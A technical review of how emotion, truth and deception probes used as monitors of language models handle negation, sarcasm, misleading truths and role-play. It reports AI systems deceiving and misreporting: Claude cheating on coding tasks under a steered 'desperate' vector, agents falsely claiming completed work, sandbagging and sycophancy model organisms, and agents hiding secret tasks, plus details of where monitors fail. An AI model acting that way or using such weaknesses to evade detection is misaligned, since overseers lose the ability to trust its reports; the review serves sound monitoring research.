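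This result is stronger evidence than the vectors' ability to recognise emotions in stories. Anthropic told Claude never to name the emotion or use a direct synonym in those stories, but they still contain words that describe the situation, as AIPsy-Affect does. Barenholtz tested how well word choice identifies the emotion, using 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model wrote under the same instruction. Averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 and picked the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% by chance. Because Claude didn't write these stories, the figures don't measure how much word choice contributed to Anthropic's vectors. Barenholtz notes that averaged word vectors can't explain the tests in which only a number changes, and regards those tests as better evidence about the model itself.

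Anthropic proposes using emotion vectors as monitors, for example to warn that a model may be about to misbehave. In one experiment, the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector while Claude worked on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly. Claude cheated more, in some cases while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. A monitor could be useful in such cases because there is no sign of the problem in the text. But the researchers strengthened the vector themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably a monitor would detect the same state when it arises on its own.

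### Good news, bad news and words that change value

The flip test in *Negative Before Positive* uses pairs of sentences such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" and the same sentence with "rejected from" in place of "accepted into". Each sentence's score is the average log-probability of next words such as "congratulations" minus that of words such as "sorry", so the test measures the model's output rather than a probe. A pair passes if the good news scores above a neutral sentence about receiving an email and the bad news scores below it. Three small models passed on 69% to 85% of pairs.

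The paper compares these rates with a chance level of 50%, which is too high. Scores with random signs would pass 25% of pairs, and a model that responded only to the topic would pass almost none, because both scores would move the same way. The test therefore rules out a response to topic alone more firmly than the paper claims, but it doesn't rule out a response to individual words. A word counter would pass this pair, because "accepted" is a positive word in good news and "rejected" is a negative word in bad news.

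The same study copied activations from the good-news or bad-news sentence into the neutral one, one layer at a time, to find where they changed the output most. Bad news had its largest effect 14% to 27% of the way through the model, and good news 53% to 66% of the way. The paper suggests that bad news may have its effect earlier because words such as "rejected" are easy to recognise without much context. If that is right, a monitor for bad news that reads an early layer is likely to fail on "I was not rejected".

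A few of the study's sentences do contain inversions. One bad-news sentence, "My contract was not renewed and I was let go this week", combines negation with a euphemism. Another, "My biopsy results came back positive and I need further treatment", is paired with "My biopsy results came back completely benign". The phrase "I need further treatment" shows that the news is bad, so a model could classify the sentence correctly while misreading "positive". The paper gives no separate result for these items.

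There appears to be no published test of a sentiment or emotion probe on medical results such as "The throat swabs came back positive". The closest test material is in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025), whose 1,000 sentiment cases include sentences that depend on the domain, such as "The horror movie was terrifying". "Terrifying" keeps its usual meaning there but counts as praise because of the film's genre. "Positive" in a test result has a separate technical meaning, so a probe that succeeds on one kind of sentence might not succeed on the other.

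Asking models for the sentiment of a text provides indirect evidence. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) gave five language models about 20,000 tweets and Reddit comments that people had labelled neutral. The models called 62% to 91% of them positive or negative. Smaller classifiers trained on the same kind of data were wrong on only 21% to 27%. The errors were correlated with particular kinds of words. For example, one model was more likely to mislabel a text as positive if it contained words about leisure, and another was more likely to mislabel a text as negative if it contained words about work.

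This suggests that everyday associations can override a neutral meaning, which is also the risk with "positive" in a medical report. But Chen and colleagues tested outputs rather than activations, and they used neutral texts rather than texts whose words and meaning point opposite ways. A model that calls too many neutral texts positive or negative might still read a biopsy result correctly. Their correlations also use error rates averaged over groups of texts, which usually makes relationships look stronger than they are for single texts. The models, which include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, are old.

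For sentiment and emotion probes, only two of the four types of inversion have direct evidence. Negation has the most evidence, though the word-level test is small and word vectors can reproduce the result for painless injuries. Sarcasm has one controlled test, and spillover could explain its result. Domain-reversed terms and euphemism have no direct test, so a developer who expects a sentiment monitor to process medical reports or tactful dismissal letters will have to run one.

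## Results for truth probes

Negation is the best-documented source of inversions for truth probes because "not" reverses which statements are true. "Paris is not in France" is false, although it mentions the same two places as the true statement "Paris is in France". A statement's word polarity here depends on whether the things it names belong together, as Paris and France do, so all simple negated statements are inversions. A probe that has learned only which things belong together will score false negated statements above true ones, so it can do worse than chance.

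### Probes trained on plain statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this on LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers. They rebuilt truth probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had published earlier that year, small neural networks that read the activation at a statement's last word. The training statements came from seven sets on topics such as animals, companies and scientific facts, and few contained a negation.

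Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on six of the seven sets of statements and tested them on the seventh. They then tested the same probes on negated versions of that set's statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Finally, they trained new probes on all seven sets plus negated statements from a different topic. The table gives the accuracy of the best of ten probes.

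| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, plain | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Facts, negated | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Facts, negated, after training with negated company statements | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies, plain | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Companies, negated | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Companies, negated, after training with negated facts | 60% | 63% | 57% |

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned something that merely correlates with truth in the training data. They suggest, among other possibilities, "true and contains no negation". But a probe for that property would call every negated statement false and get about 50% right. A probe that followed only word polarity would get about 18% of the negated facts right, since it gets about 82% of the plain ones right. The probes actually got 37%, which is between these figures, so they may have partly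 followed word polarity. The reversal could also be stronger than it looks from the 37% accuracy. If "not" lowers every score, the probe labels most negated statements false, which moves its accuracy towards 50% even if its ranking is completely reversed. AUROC would have separated this drop in scores from the reversal in ranking.

The weak results after retraining count less against truth probes than they seem to. The 550 negated company statements made up only about 3% of the training data, so a probe could get them wrong and still fit the rest of the data well. All three layers are also close to the end of the model, whereas later studies of truth probes mostly use middle layers.

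### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built cleaner test sets for the LLaMA-2 models. One contains statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", and another contains their negations. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so the country's name alone doesn't indicate whether a statement is true. They read the activation at the final full stop.

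On such balanced sets, a list of true-sounding and false-sounding words is a weak baseline for a truth probe. The probability that the model assigns to the text is a stronger one. This probability had a correlation of 0.85 with truth for plain statements about cities, but −0.63 for the negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B still assigns France the highest probability of any country. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate probable from improbable text. As truth probes, these worked well on plain statements about the meaning of Spanish words, but did worse than chance on some sets where probability and truth conflict.

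Adding the negated city statements to the training data improved the truth probes' average accuracy on the other test sets. Most of the gain was on negated statements about Spanish words, so the probes had learned something about negation that applies beyond cities. Probes trained on "x is larger than y" also improved when "x is smaller than y" was added to the training data, although neither sentence contains "not". This suggests that training on opposite statements helps by cancelling out features tied to wording, not only by exposing the probes to the word "not".

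The results also depend on the layer. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for city statements was opposite to the direction for negated city statements. The two directions were at right angles some layers later, and roughly aligned after that. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association, as between Beijing and China, and that the later layers represent truth more directly. This is an interpretation of plots, but it fits the evidence that a model needs several layers to combine "not" with the words it negates.

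They also tested whether the model uses these directions. They shifted the activations of false statements towards "true" and measured how far the model's own verdict moved the same way, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (as confident as for true statements). For directions computed as a difference of averages in LLaMA-2-70B, the effect was 0.58 when the direction was trained on plain city statements and 0.81 when it was trained on both forms. The shifted statements were about Spanish words, so the direction trained on both forms had more influence even on an unrelated topic.

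### One direction for truth and one for wording

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, give a simple account of why a probe trained on plain statements fails. They approximate the activation of a statement as

activation = μ + t·G + t·p·P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and form, and t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The grammatical form p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vectors G and P are estimated by least squares from equal numbers of statements in each set. G always points from false to true. P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

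The product t·p is +1 whenever the things named in the sentence belong together. It is +1 for "Paris is in France", where t and p are both +1, and for "Paris is not in France", where both are −1. So t·p is the word polarity, and t is the meaning polarity.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on affirmative statements. The true ones average μ + G + P and the false ones μ − G − P, so the difference between the averages points along G + P. If, for illustration, G and P are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 1.2, then after subtracting μ, any statement's score along G + P is t(1 + 1.2²p) = t(1 + 1.44p).

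| Statement | t | p | Score along G + P | Score along G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | 2.44 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −2.44 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | −0.44 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | 0.44 | −1 |

The probe along G + P separates the affirmative statements by a wide margin but gets both negated ones wrong. In the earlier model of a score, the words have an influence of 1.44 and the meaning has an influence of 1, so the words determine the classification whenever the two conflict.

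Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes the problem, because P and −P cancel in the true statements' average and the difference of averages points along G. More generally, if a share q of the training statements is negated, the difference points along G + (1 − 2q)P. In this example, the probe ranks negated statements correctly only if q is above about 15%. At 3%, the share in Levinstein and Herrmann's retraining for the facts test, a true negated statement would still score −0.35. Their probes were neural networks, so the calculation doesn't apply to them exactly, but it shows how a few negated examples can fail to help.

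The measurements fit this account well. In LLaMA3-8B, Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors from five topics and tested them on the sixth, holding out each topic in turn. G classified affirmative and negated statements accurately, while P was accurate on affirmative statements and almost always wrong on negated ones. The researchers found the same structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B.

That test makes the threshold easier to set than it would be in use, because Bürger and colleagues first subtracted the average activation of each test set. A monitor that scores one text at a time can't do this. Their full detector therefore adds a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements and uses it to adjust the threshold. It was 94% accurate on new topics, but so was logistic regression trained on the same balanced data. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which weren't in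 the training data, the detector was 75% accurate and logistic regression 70%. Balanced training data seems to matter more for negation than the choice of method, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of other changes in grammar.

### More capable models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the failure on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on negated statements about the same topic, counting an AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

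| Models | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with and without chat training | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, with and without chat training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with and without instruction training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

In the example with G and P at right angles, a probe trained on affirmative statements ranks negated ones correctly exactly when G is longer than P. The trend therefore suggests that meaning becomes stronger relative to wording as models improve. But an AUROC of 0.51 would count as a success by this standard, and a probe with that score would be useless in a monitor. The comparison also covers only eight models from two generations, the newer of which dates from 2024. A developer with a stronger model has some reason to expect better transfer, but these results don't justify leaving negated statements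 out of the training data.

### Probes trained without labels

Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a probe without knowing which statements are true. It uses pairs of opposites and relies on the fact that exactly one member of each pair is true. If the probe's outputs for the two members are p₁ and p₂, each between 0 and 1, training minimises the average of

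(1 − p₁ − p₂)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to one, and the second is small when one of them is close to zero. A truth probe would make both terms small, but so would a probe that gives 1 to every plain statement and 0 to every negated one, even though it would get only half the labels right.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that their probes usually separated plain statements from negated ones, rather than true from false. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, and this method can't score below 50%. They had tried to hide the negation by rescaling the activations of the plain and negated statements separately, as Burns and colleagues recommend, but the probes still picked it up. Bürger and colleagues reached 82% on new topics with the same method, though the result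 varied more between training runs than those of their other probes.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, turned the method into a test of consistency and applied it to 16 models. Their pairs consist of a harmful and a safe statement, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They add "Yes" or "No" to each statement, which gives four texts per pair. Let s₊ and s₋ be the probe's outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h₊ and h₋ those for the harmful one. The two metrics are

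Polar Consistency = ½[(s₊ − h₋)² + (s₋ − h₊)²] × sign(s₊ − h₊) × sign(h₋ − s₋)

Contradiction Index = s₊h₊ + s₋h₋

A probe that accepts the safe statement should reject the harmful one, so s₊ should be close to h₋. Polar Consistency, despite its name, is therefore best when it is close to zero, and a negative value means that the probe favours different statements in the "Yes" and "No" versions. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If s₊ is 0.92, s₋ is 0.08, h₊ is 0.11 and h₋ is 0.89, Polar Consistency is 0.001 and the Contradiction Index is 0.17.

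Neither metric is enough alone. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a perfect Polar Consistency of 0, and the problem shows only in its Contradiction Index of 0.5. Swapping the outputs for the safe and harmful statements changes neither metric, so a probe that consistently scores harmful statements higher gets the same results as one that consistently scores safe statements higher. Testers therefore also need to report accuracy.

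The most useful part of the study is a control in which Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless marker "ttt". They used a dataset of paired statements that differ by a negation. "Not" appears in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so it hardly predicts the label. In models with at least two billion parameters, the replacement changed Polar Consistency by 0.27 and the Contradiction Index by 0.32 on average, while switching between negated and rephrased pairs changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07. The metrics are therefore sensitive to "not" itself, not just to an extra token.

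These averages exclude layers where the probe separated harmful from safe statements poorly. Even in the larger models, accuracy reached 75% in only 28% of layers. The labels also concern harm, so the results provide little evidence about whether a probe can tell true statements from harmless false ones.

### Statements that follow other statements

Most of these tests use single sentences, whereas a monitor usually reads a statement in context. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) put a premise before each claim and described the premise as correct or incorrect. For example, the premise "December is during the winter for New York" might come before a claim about when New York's days are shortest. The word "incorrect" should reverse the premise's effect.

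The table shows average scores for logistic regression probes on layer 14 of Llama2-7b. The researchers trained these probes on claims without premises.

| Premise | Claim that the premise supports | Claim that the premise contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Affirmed | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Denied | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The probes' scores depended on context, even though the probes weren't trained on it. But denying a supporting premise still raised the score, by almost half as much as affirming it did. Schouten and colleagues point out that this need not be an error, because a model may have learned that the premise is true and disregard the denial. That explanation doesn't work for their second dataset, which describes pictures the model can't see. On that dataset, in layer 20, affirming a supporting description raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.65, and denying it still raised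 the score to 0.57. If a description implies a claim, learning that the description is wrong can only make the claim less likely. The scores therefore seem to depend partly on what the premise mentions, and not only on what the text asserts about it.

Irrelevant text also changed the scores. On average, an unrelated premise changed the layer 14 probes' scores 85% as much as a relevant one did, and a premise of random characters changed them 89% as much. Training the probes on text that included affirmed premises reduced these figures to 56% and 43%. Shifts this large could push a statement across a truth monitor's threshold, so the monitor's test set should include irrelevant sentences before some items.

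### How far a truth direction reaches

A probe that handles "not" may still fail on another kind of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds: truth by definition, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and transferred well to the other four. For instance, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on facts about the world.

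This is good evidence of transfer between topics but weaker evidence about negation. For four of the five kinds, a language model wrote true claims and then turned them into false ones, sometimes by adding "not". The procedure produces false statements such as "Peter Pan cannot fly" but few true ones such as "Paris is not in Japan", so a probe that treated "not" as a sign of falsehood would usually be right.

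Ying and colleagues also built two sets that reverse the usual relation between a statement and its setting. In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user now expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues label false statements as honest and true ones as lies. The sycophancy set uses science questions that the model has already answered. A user with impressive credentials then proposes an answer, and the model's response counts as a lie if it abandons its original answer to agree. In the matching control, the user proposes the model's original answer.

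Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both sets. In the expectation-inverted set, the labels are the opposite of the facts, so a perfect detector of factual truth would have an AUROC of 0, and a perfect detector of what the user expects would have an AUROC of 1. A result near 0.5 means that the probes detected neither, so the instruction to be dishonest almost erased their ranking of true and false statements. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, as one would expect if it had partly learned to give false statements high scores. Before using such a set, a tester has to decide whether the monitor should detect falsehood or a breach of the user's expectations.

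The sycophancy labels are less open to dispute, since the model's earlier answer shows what it would have said without pressure. The probes' failure on sycophancy depends partly on the model's later training. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama-70B but only 0.62 in the chat version. Testing a probe on a base model can therefore overestimate how well it will work on the chat model built from it.

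Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, and it did about as well on each set as the best specialised probe. They conclude that general truth directions exist alongside specific ones, but that training on a single kind of truth fails to find the general ones.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. The probes transferred between similar sets of factual questions but mostly failed to transfer between less similar sets, such as trivia and mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5.

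Ying and colleagues reply convincingly to the argument from angles. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others, so two probes can point in very different directions and still rank texts the same way. In their data, ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in transfer between sets, while a version that gives more weight to directions in which the test activations vary explained 98%.

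That reply doesn't account for the transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues measured directly, though the difference in labels may explain some of them. A model's activations can lack any sign that its answer is wrong, and a probe may then learn to recognise hard questions instead of false statements. What makes a question hard probably differs more between trivia and arithmetic than what makes a statement true.

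The two groups' results on joint training are similar. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven sets performed nearly as well as the specialised probes, but that adding up the specialised probes' weights worked about as well. A joint probe may therefore be a combination of specific directions, each of which works on one kind of text. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility too. In their experiments, shifting a model's activations along most of the specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers, while shifting them along the general direction slightly reduced it.

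Testing a monitor on a kind of text left out of its training data is more informative, because users will produce kinds that the developer didn't foresee. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six sets and tested on the seventh, performance fell substantially whichever set they left out. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even a detector trained on very diverse data.

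## Results for deception detectors

Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker says, believes and wants the listener to believe. The same sentence can be honest from one speaker and a lie from another, so a test can't create inversions just by adding a word such as "not". It needs at least four kinds of text, shown here with invented examples.

| Text | Words about deception? | Does the speaker believe it? | Meant to mislead? |
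|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report: an accountant writes, "The treasurer forged receipts and lied to the auditors." | yes | yes | no |
| Sincere-sounding lie: a builder who skipped the inspection says, "I checked every beam myself." | no | no | yes |
| Misleading truth: asked about an essay he hasn't started, Tom says, "I was up late working last night." | no | yes | yes |
| Sarcasm: after a two-hour wait, Ana says, "Such fast service." | no | no | no |

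Only the builder and Tom are deceiving anyone. A monitor that reacts to words such as "forged" flags only the accountant. A monitor that detects statements the speaker believes to be false flags the builder and Ana but misses Tom.

Each text also needs a partner with the same words and the opposite label. In these partners, the accountant could have invented the accusation, Tom could have spent the night on his essay, and Ana could be lying about the wait to persuade a friend to try the restaurant.

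### Honest reports of deception

There appears to be no controlled test of a deception probe on honest reports like the accountant's. The nearest published case is a single example in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. A user asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before its aircraft crashed, and the baseline probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. The paper suggests the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. The probe could just as well have been reacting to the topic of a cover-up.

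A probe may also react to a suspicious situation instead of what the model does in it. Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether probes can warn of a harmful action before the model takes it (*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, 2026). They wrote unsafe openings for Llama-3.1-8B to continue and read its activations at the end of each opening. Probes identified the prompt's topic area with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's next behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six cases, training on one topic area gave no benefit on another.

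In a Qwen coding model, a direction perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the original, but its score never crossed the threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe text. In the third experiment, emotion vectors in Gemma showed no difference between two prompts before the first word that differed, a limit that applies to every monitor. The Llama result is the most relevant to deception. A probe that detects the situation would flag the accountant, as well as any honest agent with an opportunity to cheat. The experiments concern harmful actions and don't directly test any of the four kinds of text.

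### Lies in sincere wording

Sincere wording can fool a classifier that reads only text. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examined the lies that a Mistral model had missed and found that the model's most common explanations included an honest tone, expressions of emotion and coherence. A probe might do better because it reads the activations of the model that is lying. But researchers often make models lie by instructing them to, so the probe may detect the instruction rather than the lie.

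*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) examined this problem in three setups: sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task), sycophancy and bias. The text that revealed the behaviour included system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) and the model's written reasoning. Filtering out this text lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setup. The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC for sandbagging was 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test. For bias, it was 0.58, compared with 0.74.

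The comparison with trained models changes the model as well as the text, so the missing text may not explain the whole drop. A model trained to give wrong answers might do so without representing any intention to hide its ability. If a tester filters the text only by ignoring activations at the giveaway tokens, later activations can still carry information from those tokens. Deleting the tokens and rerunning the model prevents this, but it may also remove the model's reason to underperform, so even a probe that detects the intention to hide ability could fail.

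*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found a similar gap between instructed deception and spontaneous deception, which no instruction had asked for. Its detectors separated instructed deception from truthful replies with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, but the AUROC for spontaneous deception was only 0.53 to 0.72. This weakness is not visible in the combined scores of 0.94 and 0.98, because only 9% of the smaller model's deceptive replies and 4% of the larger model's were spontaneous.

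### Asking the model whether it lied

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) ask the model a follow-up question and apply a probe to the activation at its "yes" or "no". They trained the probe on questions about which country a city is in, using prompts that told the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They discarded false confessions, so "yes" always followed a lie, while "no" could follow a lie or an honest answer. The training data therefore covered only three of the four combinations of yes or no with lying or honesty.

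They also reversed the polarity of the question by asking "Were you being honest?" instead of "Did you lie?", which changes the truthful reply after an honest answer from "no" to "yes". The median balanced accuracy across models, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, was 0.82 for the question about lying and 0.79 for the one about honesty. A third version, which asked whether the answer was truthful, also scored 0.79. Switching from the question about lying to the one about honesty lowered accuracy from 0.87 to 0.73 for DeepSeek-V3.2 but raised it from 0.82 to 0.85 for Qwen 3.5 4B.

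The method worked with either polarity, but each question had its own probe, so these results don't show whether a single probe would work with both. Training a probe on "Did you lie?" and testing it on "Were you being honest?" would show whether it detects lying or the word "no".

The harder test used 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw. One believes that the user is female but denies having any information about the user's gender, which is a lie in sincere wording. Cooney and colleagues checked that each model's belief appeared in its written reasoning. All three detectors below did much worse on these trained lies than on instructed ones.

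| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe trained on instructions still ranked about three quarters of pairs correctly, but its decisions were close to guesses, so much of its failure comes from the threshold. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 when a prompt, rather than training, produced the lies about gender, which suggests that the training caused the drop in its score on the trained lies. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed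 the belief.

### Better results from more varied training data

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of the same kinds of model organism, plus one of their own, and got much better results. They trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts of many kinds. Most end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and they include all four combinations of an honest or deceptive answer and an honest or deceptive reply to that question. To score a new text, the researchers add such a question, score the text once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No", and subtract one score from the other. This removes whatever the rest of the text adds equally to both scores.

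The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately does badly at mathematics. The 0.63 rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that without the example, the model may not believe it has this goal, so its denial may not be a lie. They give some independent evidence for this, but one could use the same argument to excuse almost any missed lie.

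A simpler score worked about as well as the probe on these organisms, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. It used only the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it had been truthful. A tester therefore may not need a probe to detect such lies.

The probes also detected agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. The probes' AUROC was 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agents' actions. The probes may have had an advantage, because the agents' instructions mentioned the secret task and the text monitors didn't see the system prompt. That advantage can't explain the whole result, because the harmless examples included steps that the same agents took before starting the secret task. These results are the best evidence that probes can detect sincere-sounding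 lies, but they don't cover misleading truths, which Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude by definition.

A language model that reads the whole conversation can also be a strong detector. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families by asking models a question neutrally, asking it again under pressure and looking for contradictions. Asking Qwen3-235B whether a conversation contained a lie gave an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. This score may be high partly because another language model, GPT-5, supplied the labels, changing about 25% of the original ones.

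Hopkins and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller Gemma 3 models as lie detectors. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Detectors trained on one kind of feigned inability worked on another, but those trained on factual lies failed on role-play. The study mostly covers sincere-sounding lies and doesn't test activation probes, but it shows that training on models' own lies doesn't by itself produce a general detector.

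*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) compared agents' reports with records of their actions. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of search requests, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted them all. A probe for false claims like this had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught only 19% of the 37 runs that contained such claims. It caught 57% at a 2% rate and all of them at 5%. These false-positive rates are per turn, so the rate per run could be higher.

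The probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed transcripts from Gemini models. It could therefore detect a contradiction between the report and the record, but not what the Gemini models believed. This is useful for checking agents, but it doesn't show that a probe can detect a lie from the activations of the model that is lying.

### True statements that mislead

AgentDecept also contains misleading truths. In one run, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add some songs to a playlist and remove others. It added the songs but abandoned the removals, then reported only the additions and marked the task as complete. Zhang and colleagues also trained probes for concealment and evasive wording, but only two of the 39 deceptive runs in their evaluation contained no false claim, so the result provides almost no evidence about misleading truths.

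*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tests deception detectors on statements that are true but misleading. One example is the reply of a Mr Bronston, who was asked in a hearing whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He said that his company had once had one, which was true but hid that he had also had personal accounts.

Berger wrote an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth for each of 97 questions. He then tested truth probes on these answers in three small models, presenting the answers either as single statements or as replies to the questions. The probes used on replies had also been trained on dialogues. The table shows how often the probes flagged each kind of answer.

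| Model and input | Misleading truths | Lies | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, statement alone | 54% | 84% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dialogue | 74% | 84% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B, statement alone | 57% | 79% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B, dialogue | 82% | 65% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B, statement alone | 47% | 84% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B, dialogue | 64% | 80% | 5% |

Berger concludes that ordinary truth probes miss much of the deception that uses true statements, and that training on dialogues helps. But the probes' successes may be partly due to something other than deception. A true statement doesn't mislead anyone without its question, so a probe that flags about half of the misleading statements on their own must be reacting to some other feature. In dialogues, many of the misleading replies don't answer the question. When the question is what hippos eat, the misleading reply describes what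 most African predators hunt. A probe that flags irrelevant replies would do well on this item. Adding true, irrelevant replies that mislead nobody would test whether the probes are detecting irrelevance.

### Sarcasm, fiction and role-play

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) contains the one direct test on sarcasm. The test applied two probes from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) to texts that were false but not deceptive, including sarcasm, games in which the user asks for wrong answers only, and answers in the character of an alien or a medieval peasant. In other texts, the model recited or translated somebody else's deceptive line. The probes often flagged these texts as deceptive. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the baseline probe similarly flagged many harmless fictional stories.

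Some of the false alarms may come from the threshold. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that sets it for the 2025 probes. Correcting the discrepancy reduced the share of lies caught in a role-play test from 96% to 73%, so the original threshold was too low. If Gupta and colleagues used that threshold, it would have raised their false-positive rates. All of their texts are honest, so their test can't show whether the probes score sarcasm lower than real lies.

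von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran a larger test on role-play but labelled it the opposite way. They had three models answer questions as characters such as a flat-earther, a wizard and a medieval physician. A false answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when it fits the character. They chose this rule because a false answer can harm a user whatever the model's reason for giving it. A probe that flags the medieval physician is therefore right in this test, while one that flags the medieval peasant is wrong in Gupta and colleagues' test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that one could even deny that fictional text is false. A developer has to settle this question before labelling any items.

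The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. In the first column of results, true answers follow an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones follow a character prompt, so a probe can succeed by detecting the character. In the next column, true and false answers follow the same character prompt, which removes this clue.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
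| Trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Trained on role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Trained on matched true and false replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

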